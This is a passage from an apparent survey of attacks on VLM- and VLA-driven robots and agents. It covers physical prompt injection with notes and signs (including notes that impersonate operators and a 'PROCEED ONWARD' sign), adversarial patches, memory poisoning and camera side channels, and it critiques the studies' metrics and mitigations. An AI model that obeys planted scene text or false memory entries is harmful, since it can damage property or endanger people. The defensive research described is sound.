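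In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan (2025) adapts the image in response to the model's answers. This method succeeded 84.5% of the time across several degrees of shrinking, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. These rates depend on how success is defined, because shrinking did not cause the result if the model could already read the text at full size. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model fails to report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but reports it at 64 by 64. This is a fair test of whether shrinking can reveal hidden text, although 64 by 64 is an extreme reduction. The study also tests the same images at three larger sizes.

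Image-scaling attacks are a greater danger to software agents that accept image files than to robots with cameras, because the attacker must control individual pixels of the full-size image. A printed poster cannot do that reliably, since the lens, the viewing angle and the camera's own processing blur and shift the pattern before the software shrinks it. An attacker inside the patrol robot's pipeline could control the pixels, but could also replace the whole frame. The advantage of a scaling attack is that a guard watching the full-size video would see nothing wrong. Trail of Bits recommends showing users the image that the model receives, which would help the guard but not a robot that patrols unsupervised.

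### How often attackers get this far

Most of these experiments begin after the hardest part of the attack. Malicious code is already running on the robot arm, or the attacker is already on the car's internal network. A success rate of 100% in such an experiment is a conditional probability, and the risk to a robot's owner is roughly

chance of harm = chance of access × chance of success given access

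If one robot in 10,000 runs a compromised package, an attack that depends on that package harms only one robot in 10,000, even if it always works. An attack that works a tenth of the time but needs only a device on an open network could easily harm more.

Researchers also rarely consider what else the attacker could do with the same access. Someone who controls a vehicle's network may be able to send false braking commands without having to deceive its perception. On the robot arm, the attacker took direct control and used the false readings to hide this. Altering sensor data is the main threat when the attacker can reach only that data, as at the warehouse gateway, which carries the loading bay's video but not the patrol robot's motor commands.

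Researchers support their assumptions mostly by showing that access is possible. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers gained access to cars through the diagnostic port or wireless connections. Deng and colleagues point to software bugs, malicious packages and cloud services that connect robots belonging to different owners. Neither study estimates how often attackers gain access in these ways.

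*Seeing is Not Believing* comes closest to measuring an attacker's chance of access. It examined 4,429 ready-made software containers for ROS and found that about 4,400 came from outside the main verified publishers. Those containers accounted for 7.6 million downloads, about 10% of the total. The researchers stress that this does not make the containers malicious. Estimating the chance of access would also require knowing how many of the containers hold hostile code and how many working robots run them.

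## Experiments on agents that interpret scenes with language models

A printed sheet of paper may be enough to mislead an agent that uses a VLM, because the model can read any text that its camera picks up. In this attack, which researchers call physical prompt injection, an attacker places text in a scene, and an agent that reads it treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to get into a device or a network, as they would to alter data in transit.

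### False facts and false commands

An intruder could tape a notice to the wall of the loading bay. The notice could contain a false statement, such as that the aisle is clear, or a false command, such as an order for the patrol robot to open the door.

To reject the command, the robot only needs to know who may give it orders. If only the guard and the building's scheduling software may do so, an order on a wall has no authority, however official it looks. The false fact is harder to reject because anyone may state a fact, most signs are accurate, and the robot may depend on them for door numbers, wet floors and broken lifts. To find out whether the aisle is clear, the robot has to look at it with a sensor that the intruder doesn't control.

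A VLM can read a notice perfectly and still give it authority it doesn't have. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here f_v turns the image I into numbers, f_t does the same for the written prompt p, which includes the operator's order, and the language model f_l combines the two into an answer y. The words on the notice and in the order therefore reach f_l in the same form. The model can often distinguish words that came from the picture, but only its training makes it less likely to act on them. The software has no fixed rule that only p can give instructions.

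A correct entry in the robot's context would be "a notice on the wall tells robots to open the door". The attack succeeds if the model acts as though the entry were "open the door". Better text recognition would not prevent this mistake, and could make it more common by letting the robot read more notices.

### Twenty notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested how often models make this mistake. They took overhead photographs of a robot arm's workspace, which contained three baskets and a table with plastic fruit and vegetables on it. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. Each model received one photograph and an order to put a fruit in the blue basket, and answered with an item, a basket, a list of steps and a short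 explanation. No arm carried out the plans, so the results cover only the models' decisions.

A printed note lay on the table below the baskets. The researchers wrote 20 notes in four categories, plus a harmless greeting for comparison. They tested each combination of the 21 notes, three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the order and three models ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket that the note was meant to make it choose. The results table shows averages over the three wordings.

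| Category | What the notes do | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect signage | Label a place, as an ordinary sign would | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task redefinition | Give a different sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Authority impersonation | Pretend to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Conflict injection | Contradict the order | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
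| All 20 notes | | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The greeting never produced a wrong choice, so the content of the notes caused the errors. But the overall rates are a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve, because they average strong notes with useless ones. An attacker who had tested the notes beforehand would use only the best. On average across the three models, the success rate was 80% for a note claiming an operator's override and 67% for one that simply forbade the blue basket.

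The study is also smaller than its 5,670 trials make it look. It gave the same 189 questions to all three models and ran each question ten times per model, at the setting that varies a model's answers least. The questions included only 20 different attacks, and 20 notes written by another author might give quite different rates.

The zeros for indirect signage also do not prove that the models rejected the labels, because a model could have accepted some of them and still used the correct basket. Labels such as "Common drop zone" name no colour, and the blue basket stood in the middle of the row in every arrangement.

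More detailed orders did not protect the models. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41.2% of the time when the order spelled out the whole sorting rule and 21.3% of the time when it named only the destination. Notes that rewrote the rule worked only when the order had spelled it out. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives such a note something to overwrite.

The four categories do not separate factual claims from commands. For example, one authority note falsely claimed that the blue basket was out of service. It succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-4o and 82% against Gemini, but 3% against Qwen. In one answer, GPT-4o said it could not carry out the order because the basket was disabled, and chose the red one. A robot could make this error even if it refused every order written on a sign.

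### Noticing a note and obeying it

Samarakoon and colleagues divide the success rate into two parts:

P(success) ≈ P(mention) × P(success | mention)

GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials, P(mention), and the attack succeeded in 76.7% of those trials, P(success | mention), so both happened in 26.9% of all trials. The corresponding values of P(mention) and P(success | mention) were 52.1% and 56.4% for Gemini, and 24.2% and 20.7% for Qwen.

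Qwen resists attacks mostly because it obeys the notes less often. If it had mentioned notes as often as GPT-4o did, the attack success rate against it would have risen only from 5.0% to 7.3%. If GPT-4o had mentioned them as rarely as Qwen did, attacks on it would still have succeeded 18.6% of the time. Gemini noticed the most notes but also openly rejected the most, mentioning and dismissing the note in 29.6% of failed attacks, compared with 11.2% for GPT-4o.

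In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The researchers conclude that the models read the text and then consciously complied. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the required answer format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so the model may have added the explanation as a justification afterwards. A program also identified mentions by searching for key words, so it counted a note as unnoticed if a model read it and silently ignored it.

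### What three mitigations cost

The researchers then tried three ways to protect the models, again with all 20 notes. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Mitigation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt to ignore text instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
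| Masking all text before the model sees the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning adds almost no overhead, but when the order included the full sorting rule, GPT-4o still acted on two notes in every trial. One forbade the blue basket, and the other claimed it was out of service. The second note contains no instruction, so a warning about instructions may not cover it, but that doesn't explain why the first note worked.

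For the second check, the model receives the photograph, the order and the proposed plan in a fresh conversation and judges whether the plan follows the order. This requires another model call for every plan, and the checker sees the same note.

Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but it also stops the robot from reading. None of the mitigations reduced performance on the sorting task with the harmless greeting, but that task required no reading. Masking would hinder a patrol robot that has to find door 14. The study didn't include notes designed to get past the mitigations, such as lettering that a text detector misses but a VLM can read.

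### Signs for drones and vehicles

Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and can send test pictures to the model. A language model proposes phrases for a sign, and a search program then looks for a combination of phrase and colours that works in several pictures. The researchers tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

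On pictures that the search had not used, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 71% of the time when choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, 82% when choosing a driving action, and 91% when identifying a police car from the air. InternVL's rates were 52%, 51% and 67%. But InternVL gave the attacker's driving answer in 33% of the pictures even without a sign, so the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

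The wording of a sign mattered most, though its appearance also made a large difference. In the landing task, signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded against GPT-4o 6% of the time. Signs with well-chosen words succeeded 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in optimised colours.

Several of the signs used in the study's "command hijacking" attack stated false facts instead of giving commands. One said that a debris-covered roof was safe to land on. In a flight simulator, the drone chose the clear roof every time without the sign, but chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with it. Another sign labelled a civilian car as a police car.

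In one test, a small real vehicle had an obstacle directly ahead and a sign in view that read "PROCEED ONWARD". GPT-4o recognised the obstacle, warned that moving forward could cause a collision and read the sign correctly. It then treated the sign's instruction as evidence that moving forward was safe, and gave this more weight than the visible obstacle.

Given photographs from this vehicle's camera, GPT-4o output a command to proceed for 4% of those without a sign, 88% of those with a sign on the obstacle and 93% of those with a sign beside it. InternVL's rates were 17%, 54% and 42%, respectively. These rates count commands, not actual collisions.

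In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows only the name of the model or system, never sees its prompts or answers, and so cannot test the attack on it in advance. Their method picks texts that a different model reads reliably and places them where a substitute vision model's attention is highest.

In a small demonstration, the researchers told four models that they were called Nova and showed them pictures containing an order. All four obeyed when the order addressed Nova, and none did when it addressed Bob. The models behaved as if knowing their name were proof of authority, which it is not.

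Ling and colleagues tested ten models in two simulators and six of them on a camera-equipped ground vehicle. On the vehicle, the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation tests, depending on the model. In the simulators, Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 16% to 35%. The researchers think this may be because it was worse at reading text in pictures. If so, the protection was accidental, and a better model might not have it.

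Distance and angle limited the attack. With the text one metre from the vehicle, it succeeded against GPT-4o 93% of the time. At five metres, it succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4o and between 5% and 31% against the other five models. At an angle of 60 degrees, success fell to between 3% and 31%, although the study describes the attack as highly robust to viewpoint. These limits matter less for a robot that drives towards the text, because the letters grow larger as it approaches and it needs to obey them only once to open a door.

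The success measure is generous, however. An attack counted as successful if a chosen word, such as "stop", appeared anywhere in the model's answer, so a reply that it would ignore a sign telling it to stop would also have counted.

Ling and colleagues also tested masking text. Masking all of it worked best but removed signs that the robot might need. Masking only suspicious keywords kept more useful text but let more attacks through, because a malicious notice can use ordinary words.

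### Giving an order a reason

A false fact can also make a false command more persuasive. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied this in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controlled one to three robots. The robots' software could not read signs, so the researchers added the attacker's text to the robots' list of observations, as though text recognition had worked perfectly. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a robot has read a notice, not how often it would manage to read one. The researchers measured success as the share of the attacker's steps that the simulator confirmed.

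In one test, a robot had to put food in the fridge while the attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg. The robot completed 20% of the attacker's steps when the text simply ordered it to break them, and 70% when the text also claimed that both objects were contaminated. A false report of a leaking fridge stopped the robot from putting away any food, although the robot seldom did what the attacker proposed instead. Each result comes from only five runs, so the percentages are rough.

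The attack was less successful when it required a longer sequence of steps. Averaged over three kinds of text, the robot completed 63% of the steps when there were two, but 15% when there were four that had to be done in order.

False text in one robot's observations can also affect another robot. GPT-4o-mini received the observations of both robots in one prompt and chose an action for each. The second robot took part in the attack in all five runs when only the first robot's observations contained the false text, but the first robot never took part when only the second robot's observations contained it. Nagaraja and colleagues also found that the model tended to give the extra work to robots later in the list, even when both had received the false text, which may be a simpler explanation than the one they give. They attribute the difference to the model choosing the first robot's action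 before it reached the false text, which is doubtful because a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes anything.

In 13 of the 30 attack runs with several robots, the team completed both its normal task and the attacker's. A supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed the attack in those runs.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

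| Study | What the attacker knows | Models | Setting | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | The sorting task | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B | Photographs of a real workspace | Model chooses the attacker's item and basket |
| Burbano and colleagues | The system prompt and the model's answers to test pictures | GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 8B | Recorded and simulated pictures, a flight simulator, a small vehicle | Model gives the attacker's answer |
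| Ling and colleagues | The name of the model or system | Ten models, including GPT-4o | Two simulators, a ground vehicle | A chosen word appears in the answer |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | The surroundings and the robots' names | GPT-4o-mini | Simulated kitchen, with text added directly to observations | Share of the attacker's steps completed |

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 27% of the time on the sorting table, 71% to 91% on *CHAI*'s unseen pictures, and 88% to 98% in Ling and colleagues' simulators. These rates don't show that the attacker who knew least had the best method, because the sorting study averaged all its notes, while the other two selected effective texts before measuring. The sorting study's best notes reached 100% against the more vulnerable models under some orders. A model can also produce a single word such as "stop" more easily than a complete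 plan that names the wrong basket.

An attack that counts as a success in one study can count as a failure in another. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tests VLMs for wearable devices, which might tell a user which way to walk. If the exit is on the left, an attack succeeds only if the model answers "right" without attributing its answer to text in the scene. This rule makes sense for a device with a human user, who could judge the sign for themselves if the device mentioned it. But in almost every successful attack on the sorting models, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the same rule could count those attacks as failures.

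*Devil in the Lens* also tested newer models than the other studies did, and its 12 models include Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. Larger models were generally easier to mislead. Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B were among the most vulnerable, whereas the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant model on the sorting table. The two Qwen results come from different tasks with different definitions of success, so they don't prove that size made the difference, but they show that a good result for one model isn't enough reason to trust its whole family.

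Even these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so none of the rates can replace a test of a robot that uses a current model. A newer model probably reads small or slanted text better, which helps the attacker, but it may also be better at recognising that a notice has no authority.

### Patches that change a robot's movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model converts images directly into movements, so an attacker can disrupt it without using words. The attacker prints a pattern much like the patches that fool conventional object detectors, but optimises it to change the robot's actions. Because the pattern contains no factual claim or command, an investigator may find no false sentence in the robot's context afterwards.

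Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, explain how such a patch can work. To choose a movement, many VLAs compare an internal query with every region of the picture. If region i gets a matching score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and regions with higher weights have more influence on the movement. The weights always add up to 1, so a region can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose a picture has three regions: the object to pick up (score 3), the robot's gripper (score 2) and an empty piece of table (score 0). Their weights are about 71%, 26% and 4%. If an attacker lays a patch with a score of 6 on the empty table, the patch gets 94% of the weight, the object 5% and the gripper 2%. The object is still in full view, but the model makes little use of it when choosing where to move.

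Yin and Zhang tested patches on three VLAs in simulation, with an attacker who had full access to the models' internals. OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, failed 23.2% of its tasks without a patch, 49.5% with a randomly patterned one and 100% with an optimised one. For π₀, a model with a different design, the figures were 14.5%, 19.2% and 62.6%. On OpenVLA, patches optimised only to attract attention caused far more failures than those optimised only to scramble the picture's features and its match with the instruction, which supports their explanation at least for that model.

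The random patches are an important comparison because any unfamiliar object can cause errors in a weak model. A random patch more than doubled OpenVLA's failure rate.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested an adversarial patch on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. The attacker sees only the opening moments of a task but still needs information from inside the model. The researchers printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it in the workspace, facing the overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% when putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% when moving a toy tiger between bowls, with 50 trials per condition.

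Drops that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the physical test compared the workspace with the patch only to one without it, so any bright square of paper might have caused part of the drop. The arm was also unreliable to begin with, failing more than a quarter of its attempts at the easier task.

Attackers may not always need access to the model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made a real robot fail in every tested run, even though the attacker could not inspect the robot's model. The researchers describe this physical test as qualitative and note that real robots can partly offset bad decisions by smoothing their movements.

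Making a robot fail is also easier than making it take a specific action. If the patrol robot used a VLA, a patch that ruined its movements might keep a door shut when an intruder wanted it open. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) pursues the harder goal with natural-looking patches that steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. In one version of the attack, the attacker only needs to submit pictures and instructions and see the movements the model predicts.

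### False observations that stay in memory

An agent may still have a notice's contents in memory after an attacker takes the notice down. *MemForm* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, separates two ways of putting a false record in memory. An attacker with access to the memory can write the record directly, while one without access can supply false observations that lead the agent to record a false conclusion. The replayed video of the empty loading bay is an example of the second, because the robot itself writes the note that the bay was clear.

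The best-developed evidence on direct writing comes from web agents, which browse the internet for a user and have no cameras. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) altered only the stored context of two such agents. The agents' existing defences, which labelled web pages as data and warned against misuse, stopped most simple instructions hidden in pages. They did not stop false steps inserted into an agent's stored plan, because the agent took these steps for its own earlier work. The false steps succeeded up to three times as often as comparable attacks through prompts.

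One of the two agents, which had a separate planning component, usually rejected false steps that had nothing to do with the user's request. False steps fooled it more often when each seemed to follow from the one before. Attacks succeeded most often on requests for opinions (94.7%), perhaps because the agent had no facts to check the false plan against.

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes an attack on agents that keep images in long-term memory. The attacker replaces the image in a record but leaves its accurate description unchanged, so a program that checks only the stored text would not detect the attack. When the agent later retrieves the record to answer an unrelated question, it recalls a real event incorrectly.

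The nearest test with robots is the simulated kitchen, although its false observations came from inserted text, not a camera. Nagaraja and colleagues separated the two robots' prompts so that the second robot no longer saw the first one's observations. This stopped the false text from spreading directly, but the robots still shared a memory. Eleven versions of the attack failed to make the second robot do anything harmful. The twelfth, which claimed that a contaminated egg was endangering the food the robot was carrying, succeeded.

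In all five runs with this version, the false claim entered the shared memory. It appeared in the second robot's stated reasons in four runs. In one of those, the robot broke the egg after finishing its own task. In the other three, it kept doing the right job, but for a false reason. Five runs are too few to estimate the rate of harm, which could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

None of these experiments followed a false camera image through a robot's memory to a later physical action. However, work on agents that no one had attacked provides direct evidence that a false belief in memory can cause later errors. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that built towers from blocks had recorded in its memory file that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.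 Repairing the patrol robot's memory would be harder, because its owner would first have to discover that the note about the empty bay was false and then find every later conclusion the robot had based on it.

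## Experiments on what sensors and their traffic leak

The attacks described so far falsify what an agent perceives. An eavesdropper tries to learn what the agent perceives without changing it. This can be done by stealing a password or stored footage, but researchers have also found methods that need no login. They have picked up radio waves from a camera's cable, measured the volume of encrypted video, and studied the outputs of models trained on camera images.

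### Radio waves from a camera's cable

The cable between an image sensor and its processor can pick up an attacker's radio waves, and it also emits its own. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a camera's picture from these emissions in *EM Eye*.

The sensor sends each pixel as bits, encoded as a voltage that switches between two levels. Each switch changes the current in the cable, and a changing current radiates. Encryption does not help, because the processor has not yet encrypted or compressed the data. The sensor also sends the pixels in a fixed order, row by row from the top, so a signal's arrival time shows where it belongs in the picture. An eavesdropper who has worked out how long a row and a frame last can cut the signal into rows and stack them into an image.

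The result is a poor copy. An affordable receiver captures only a small part of the signal, so on one test camera a row of 1,920 pixels came out 186 pixels wide. The copy has no colour, and its brightness is wrong because the signal's strength depends roughly on how often the bits switch, not on the number they represent. An overexposed pixel has the value 1023, or 1111111111 in binary, which involves no switching, while a pixel a third as bright may have the value 341, or 0101010101, which switches at every step. A bright window can therefore appear as a dark patch. Long and colleagues corrected many of these faults by averaging successive frames, combining several radio bands and training a neural network on pairs of original and leaked pictures, though the network sometimes garbled small lettering.

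The researchers tested four development boards and 12 commercial devices. The table shows only the commercial ones. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect copy. The last column compares the number of faces software found in the leaked and original pictures.

| Device | Number tested | Greatest distance for an intelligible picture | Similarity at 1 cm | Faces found at 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
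| Smartphones | 4 | 1–30 cm | 0.24–0.31 | 36–70% |
| Home cameras | 6 | 50 cm–5 m | 0.19–0.35 | 23–67% |
| Dashboard cameras | 2 | 2.5–3 m | 0.29–0.30 | 17–21% |

All eight home and dashboard cameras leaked enough signal for someone to eavesdrop through a window, door or wall. In one demonstration, an antenna stood outside an office, 1.5 metres from a home camera, and the recovered pictures showed a person asleep on a couch and a document on a desk.

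The quality scores come from tests at 1 centimetre, with the cameras pointed at still pictures on a monitor. For 5 metres, the researchers gave no scores and described the pictures only as intelligible. Averaging frames also works best when nothing moves. The warehouse's fixed camera, mounted on an outside wall, would be a much easier target than the patrol robot's camera, whose view keeps changing.

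Cable length explains much of the difference between devices. On the development boards, a 3-centimetre cable could be eavesdropped on from 50 centimetres away, and a 50-centimetre cable from 4.5 metres away. Phones tend to have short, well-shielded cables, while makers of home cameras often save money by leaving longer ones unshielded. Wrapping a cable in aluminium foil weakened the signal by 14 decibels, or about 27 times in power, though the picture was still recognisable from 1 centimetre away. Since radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance, that reduction should cut the range to about a fifth, from 5 metres to 1.

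Some cameras compress the picture before sending it along the cable. Compression prevented Long and colleagues from rebuilding a USB webcam's images, but a simple classifier could still identify with 90% accuracy which of 100 known face pictures the webcam was viewing.

### Making a quiet device leak

Slow signals, such as the current that drives a loudspeaker, radiate too weakly for this kind of eavesdropping. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, found a way round that by aiming a radio wave at the device. Amplifiers and similar components do not respond in exact proportion to their input, and part of their output follows its square. If s is the device's own signal and c is the injected wave, that part is proportional to

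(s + c)² = s² + c² + 2sc

The term 2sc is the injected wave with its strength varying with s. The device's wiring radiates this wave, and the attacker recovers s from the changes in strength.

The 11 devices in the main test were six headphone set-ups, a landline phone, two fans and two lamps. The only sensors Yan and colleagues tested were microphones, whose signals are hundreds of times weaker than a headphone's. They recovered intelligible speech from the microphones at up to about 30 centimetres. They did not test cameras, and it is unclear whether injection would add much there, because a camera's cable already carries fast signals that radiate on their own.

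The attack picked up headphone audio from up to 6 metres away, or 30 metres with a power amplifier. The 6-metre limit is the distance at which it could still recognise a steady test tone in at least five of 30 trials. At 5 metres, it recovered only 4.4% of spoken words from one of the headphones with that 6-metre range. It was much better at detecting simple states. Also at 5 metres, it identified one fan's speed setting every time, which a burglar could use to infer that someone in a smart home has gone to bed.

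### Encrypted video that grows when something moves

A network camera compresses its video because successive frames are usually almost the same. In the common H.264 format, it sends a complete frame at intervals and, in between, mostly the differences from earlier frames. A camera watching a loading bay therefore sends little data between complete frames while the bay is empty, and more when someone walks through.

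Encryption leaves these differences in size largely unchanged. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes such leaks as a by-product of designing for efficiency, not a defect in the encryption. A stronger cipher would not prevent them, because the eavesdropper does not try to break the encryption.

One camera's traffic shows how much the scene is changing, but not where. In *Tracking without Seeing*, Yetim, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined traffic from several cameras to locate a moving object. Their system, GraySense, first uses the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to work out where each video frame ends, then adds up the packet sizes to get the frame's size. A second model estimates the object's position from the frame sizes of all the cameras.

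Their explanation is geometric. Against a still background, an object that fills more of the picture changes more pixels. For a ball of radius r straight ahead of a camera with focal length f, the area of its image is

S = πr²f² / (z² − r²)

where z is the distance to the ball. When the ball is far away, doubling the distance cuts the area to about a quarter. The size of the image therefore indicates how far in front of the camera the ball is, but leaves open how far it is to the left or right. A camera looking from another side narrows that down, and the ball must be where the two estimates cross.

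Speed and surface pattern also affect frame size, so the researchers tested whether area linked frame size to position. In a simulation with a ball, they trained one model to estimate areas from frame sizes and another to estimate positions from those areas. Combined, the two models had an average error of 0.43 metres, close to the 0.37 metres of a single model trained on the whole task. This supports the explanation, though it does not prove that the single model works the same way.

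The main experiment placed four cameras at a junction in a driving simulator and sent their video over an emulated wireless network.

| What the tracker received | Average position error |
|---|---|
| The video itself | 0.78 m |
| The exact size of every frame | 2.34 m |
| Encrypted packets, default network speed | 2.33 m |
| Encrypted packets, three other network speeds | 2.60–2.96 m |

The smallest vehicle was 4.61 metres long, so an error of 2.33 metres is about half its length. At the default speed, encryption and network delays did not measurably reduce the tracker's accuracy. All of the loss came from having frame sizes instead of pictures.

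A real eavesdropper would find this harder. The simulation had one moving vehicle at a time, a still background and identical cameras that stayed in the same places for training and testing. Training also required a record of the vehicle's position, so an attacker would have to drive through the junction with a satellite-navigation receiver while recording the cameras' traffic, or build a good simulation of the junction. The vehicles followed only four routes in the main test and 16 in a harder one, where the error was 2.25 metres. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from learning the routes, and a person crossing a warehouse floor could take many more.

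In a follow-up, *Beyond Direct Sensing*, Dong, Eyunni and colleagues (2026) used each camera's traffic only to detect whether and when a vehicle had passed. On 242 simulated recordings, their detector found every passage and raised about two false alarms per hundred real passages. They then simulated journeys through a district with 12 sensors around its edge that the tracker could read directly. Using only those sensors, the tracker lost the vehicle (its typical error exceeded 100 metres) in 35.8% of journeys. Adding passage reports from 15 encrypted cameras, with errors like the detector's, reduced this to 0.3%. A single report reveals little, but the tracker can rule out most alternatives because a vehicle has to follow the roads and needs time to get from one camera to the next.

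Both studies assume a listener who is within wireless range of the cameras but needs no password or line of sight. If the video travels by cable, the listener must tap the network or control part of the route. The patrol robot's own camera would leak less, because its whole view changes whenever the robot moves.

### The cost of steady traffic

The leak disappears if the camera sends the same amount of data at the same rate whatever is happening. Making all packets the same size is not enough, because an eavesdropper can count them. With 1,400-byte packets, a quiet frame of 2,000 bytes needs two and a busy one of 12,000 bytes needs nine. Many encoders have a constant-bitrate setting, but it usually holds the average steady over a period and lets the size of individual frames vary.

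Yetim and colleagues list padding and constant-rate transmission as defences and warn that they use more bandwidth, add delay and reduce picture quality, but they do not measure these effects. As a rough example, if the loading-bay camera produces 0.5 megabits a second when the bay is still and 4 during the 2% of the time when something moves, it averages 0.57 megabits a second. Padding the stream to a constant 4 megabits a second would send about seven times as much data.

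A constant rate of 1 megabit a second would less than double the data, but the camera could not send video fast enough during movement. Ten seconds of activity would produce 40 megabits, but the camera could send only 10 in that time. The last frame would arrive 30 seconds late unless the camera reduced the picture quality, so the guard would get late or lower-quality video when someone is in the bay. The full rate is easier to justify on a wired network with spare capacity than on a crowded wireless one or a metered link to a cloud service.

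### Whether a recording trained the robot

Emissions and traffic reveal what a camera sees now, while a model can reveal information about the recordings its developer used to train it. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a recording tries to find out whether it was in the training data.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained VLAs on half of the demonstrations in each of four sets of simulated robot tasks and kept the other half back. Developers often train these models many times over on a small set of demonstrations, so the models reproduce those movements more closely than new ones. One attack gives the model an image and instruction from a recording and compares the model's movement â with the recorded movement a:

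score = −(|â₁ − a₁| + |â₂ − a₂| + …)

A score near zero suggests that the model was trained on the recording. The attack needs no access to the model's internals. On single moments from a recording, its AUC was 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for π₀-FAST, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of moments not used in training, it identified 70% of those used to train OpenVLA.

The AUC for OpenVLA rose to 1.00 when the attacker had whole demonstrations, which gave more evidence. The attacker did not need the recorded movements, because OpenVLA moved more smoothly when shown images it had trained on. Smoothness alone gave an AUC of 0.999 on OpenVLA but only about 0.61 on π₀-FAST, so how well this method works depends heavily on the model. Each set of tasks was tested with 100 demonstrations used in training and 100 that were not, which is too few to measure very low false-alarm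 rates.

Peng and colleagues call this a practical risk, but the attacker must already have the images, usually know the original instruction, and be able to feed both to the model and read its exact movements. Watching a robot in a corridor would not be enough. The attack also reveals only whether a recording the attacker already has was in the training data. That can still be sensitive if it shows that a hospital robot was trained on a particular patient's care. The same test could help the owner of a recording discover that a company had used it without permission.

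Preventing the leak is difficult because it grows as the model learns. On one set of tasks, the attack's AUC rose from 0.50 before training to 0.91 after 3,000 steps, while the robot became better at the tasks. Adding noise to the movements or rounding them hid membership but badly reduced task success. Randomly switching off parts of the network during use worked better. It lowered the AUC to 0.72, and the robot succeeded at 67% of tasks, compared with around 70% without this defense.

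VLMs that produce text have a similar weakness. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an attacker who has only an image and repeatedly asks the model to describe it. The descriptions are more alike if the image was in the training data.

*SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which anyone able to run a robot's personalised control model could infer its user's preferences from the robot's behaviour. One proposed remedy makes the model fall back on general behaviour unless the user supplies a key.

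### Private facts in ordinary pictures

A VLM can also infer private facts about people that a camera never recorded directly. An eavesdropper who uses a model this way gets those facts from the new image, not from the model's training data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and asked VLMs and 60 human participants to infer the contributors' personal attributes. The VLMs were more accurate than the humans on every attribute. Guesses about income depended on objects in the surroundings, and guesses about occupation depended mainly on the person. The models' explanations were unreliable. The models often cited mobile phones as evidence, although phones made their guesses worse.

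A model can beat human guessers and still be inaccurate. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports scores as high as 78 out of 100 for attributes such as occupation and hobbies on a synthetic test with social-media posts, but every model scored below 6 for income. Zhang and colleagues also used videos that people had chosen to publish, and less than a quarter were filmed in the first person. A home robot's camera captures the same rooms every day, and nobody has tidied them for an audience. This repetition may matter a great deal, because *MultiPriv* (2025), which tested more than 50 VLMs, attributes most of the risk to reasoning that links facts across images rather than to recognising what is in a single image.

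The attacker still needs another leak to get the pictures, and none of these studies recovered a live camera frame from a model's output. Inference of this kind makes that leak more harmful. Long and colleagues did not test whether a VLM could profile someone from the grey, distorted pictures that leak from a cable.

### An image, a position or a yes

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Access | Distance |
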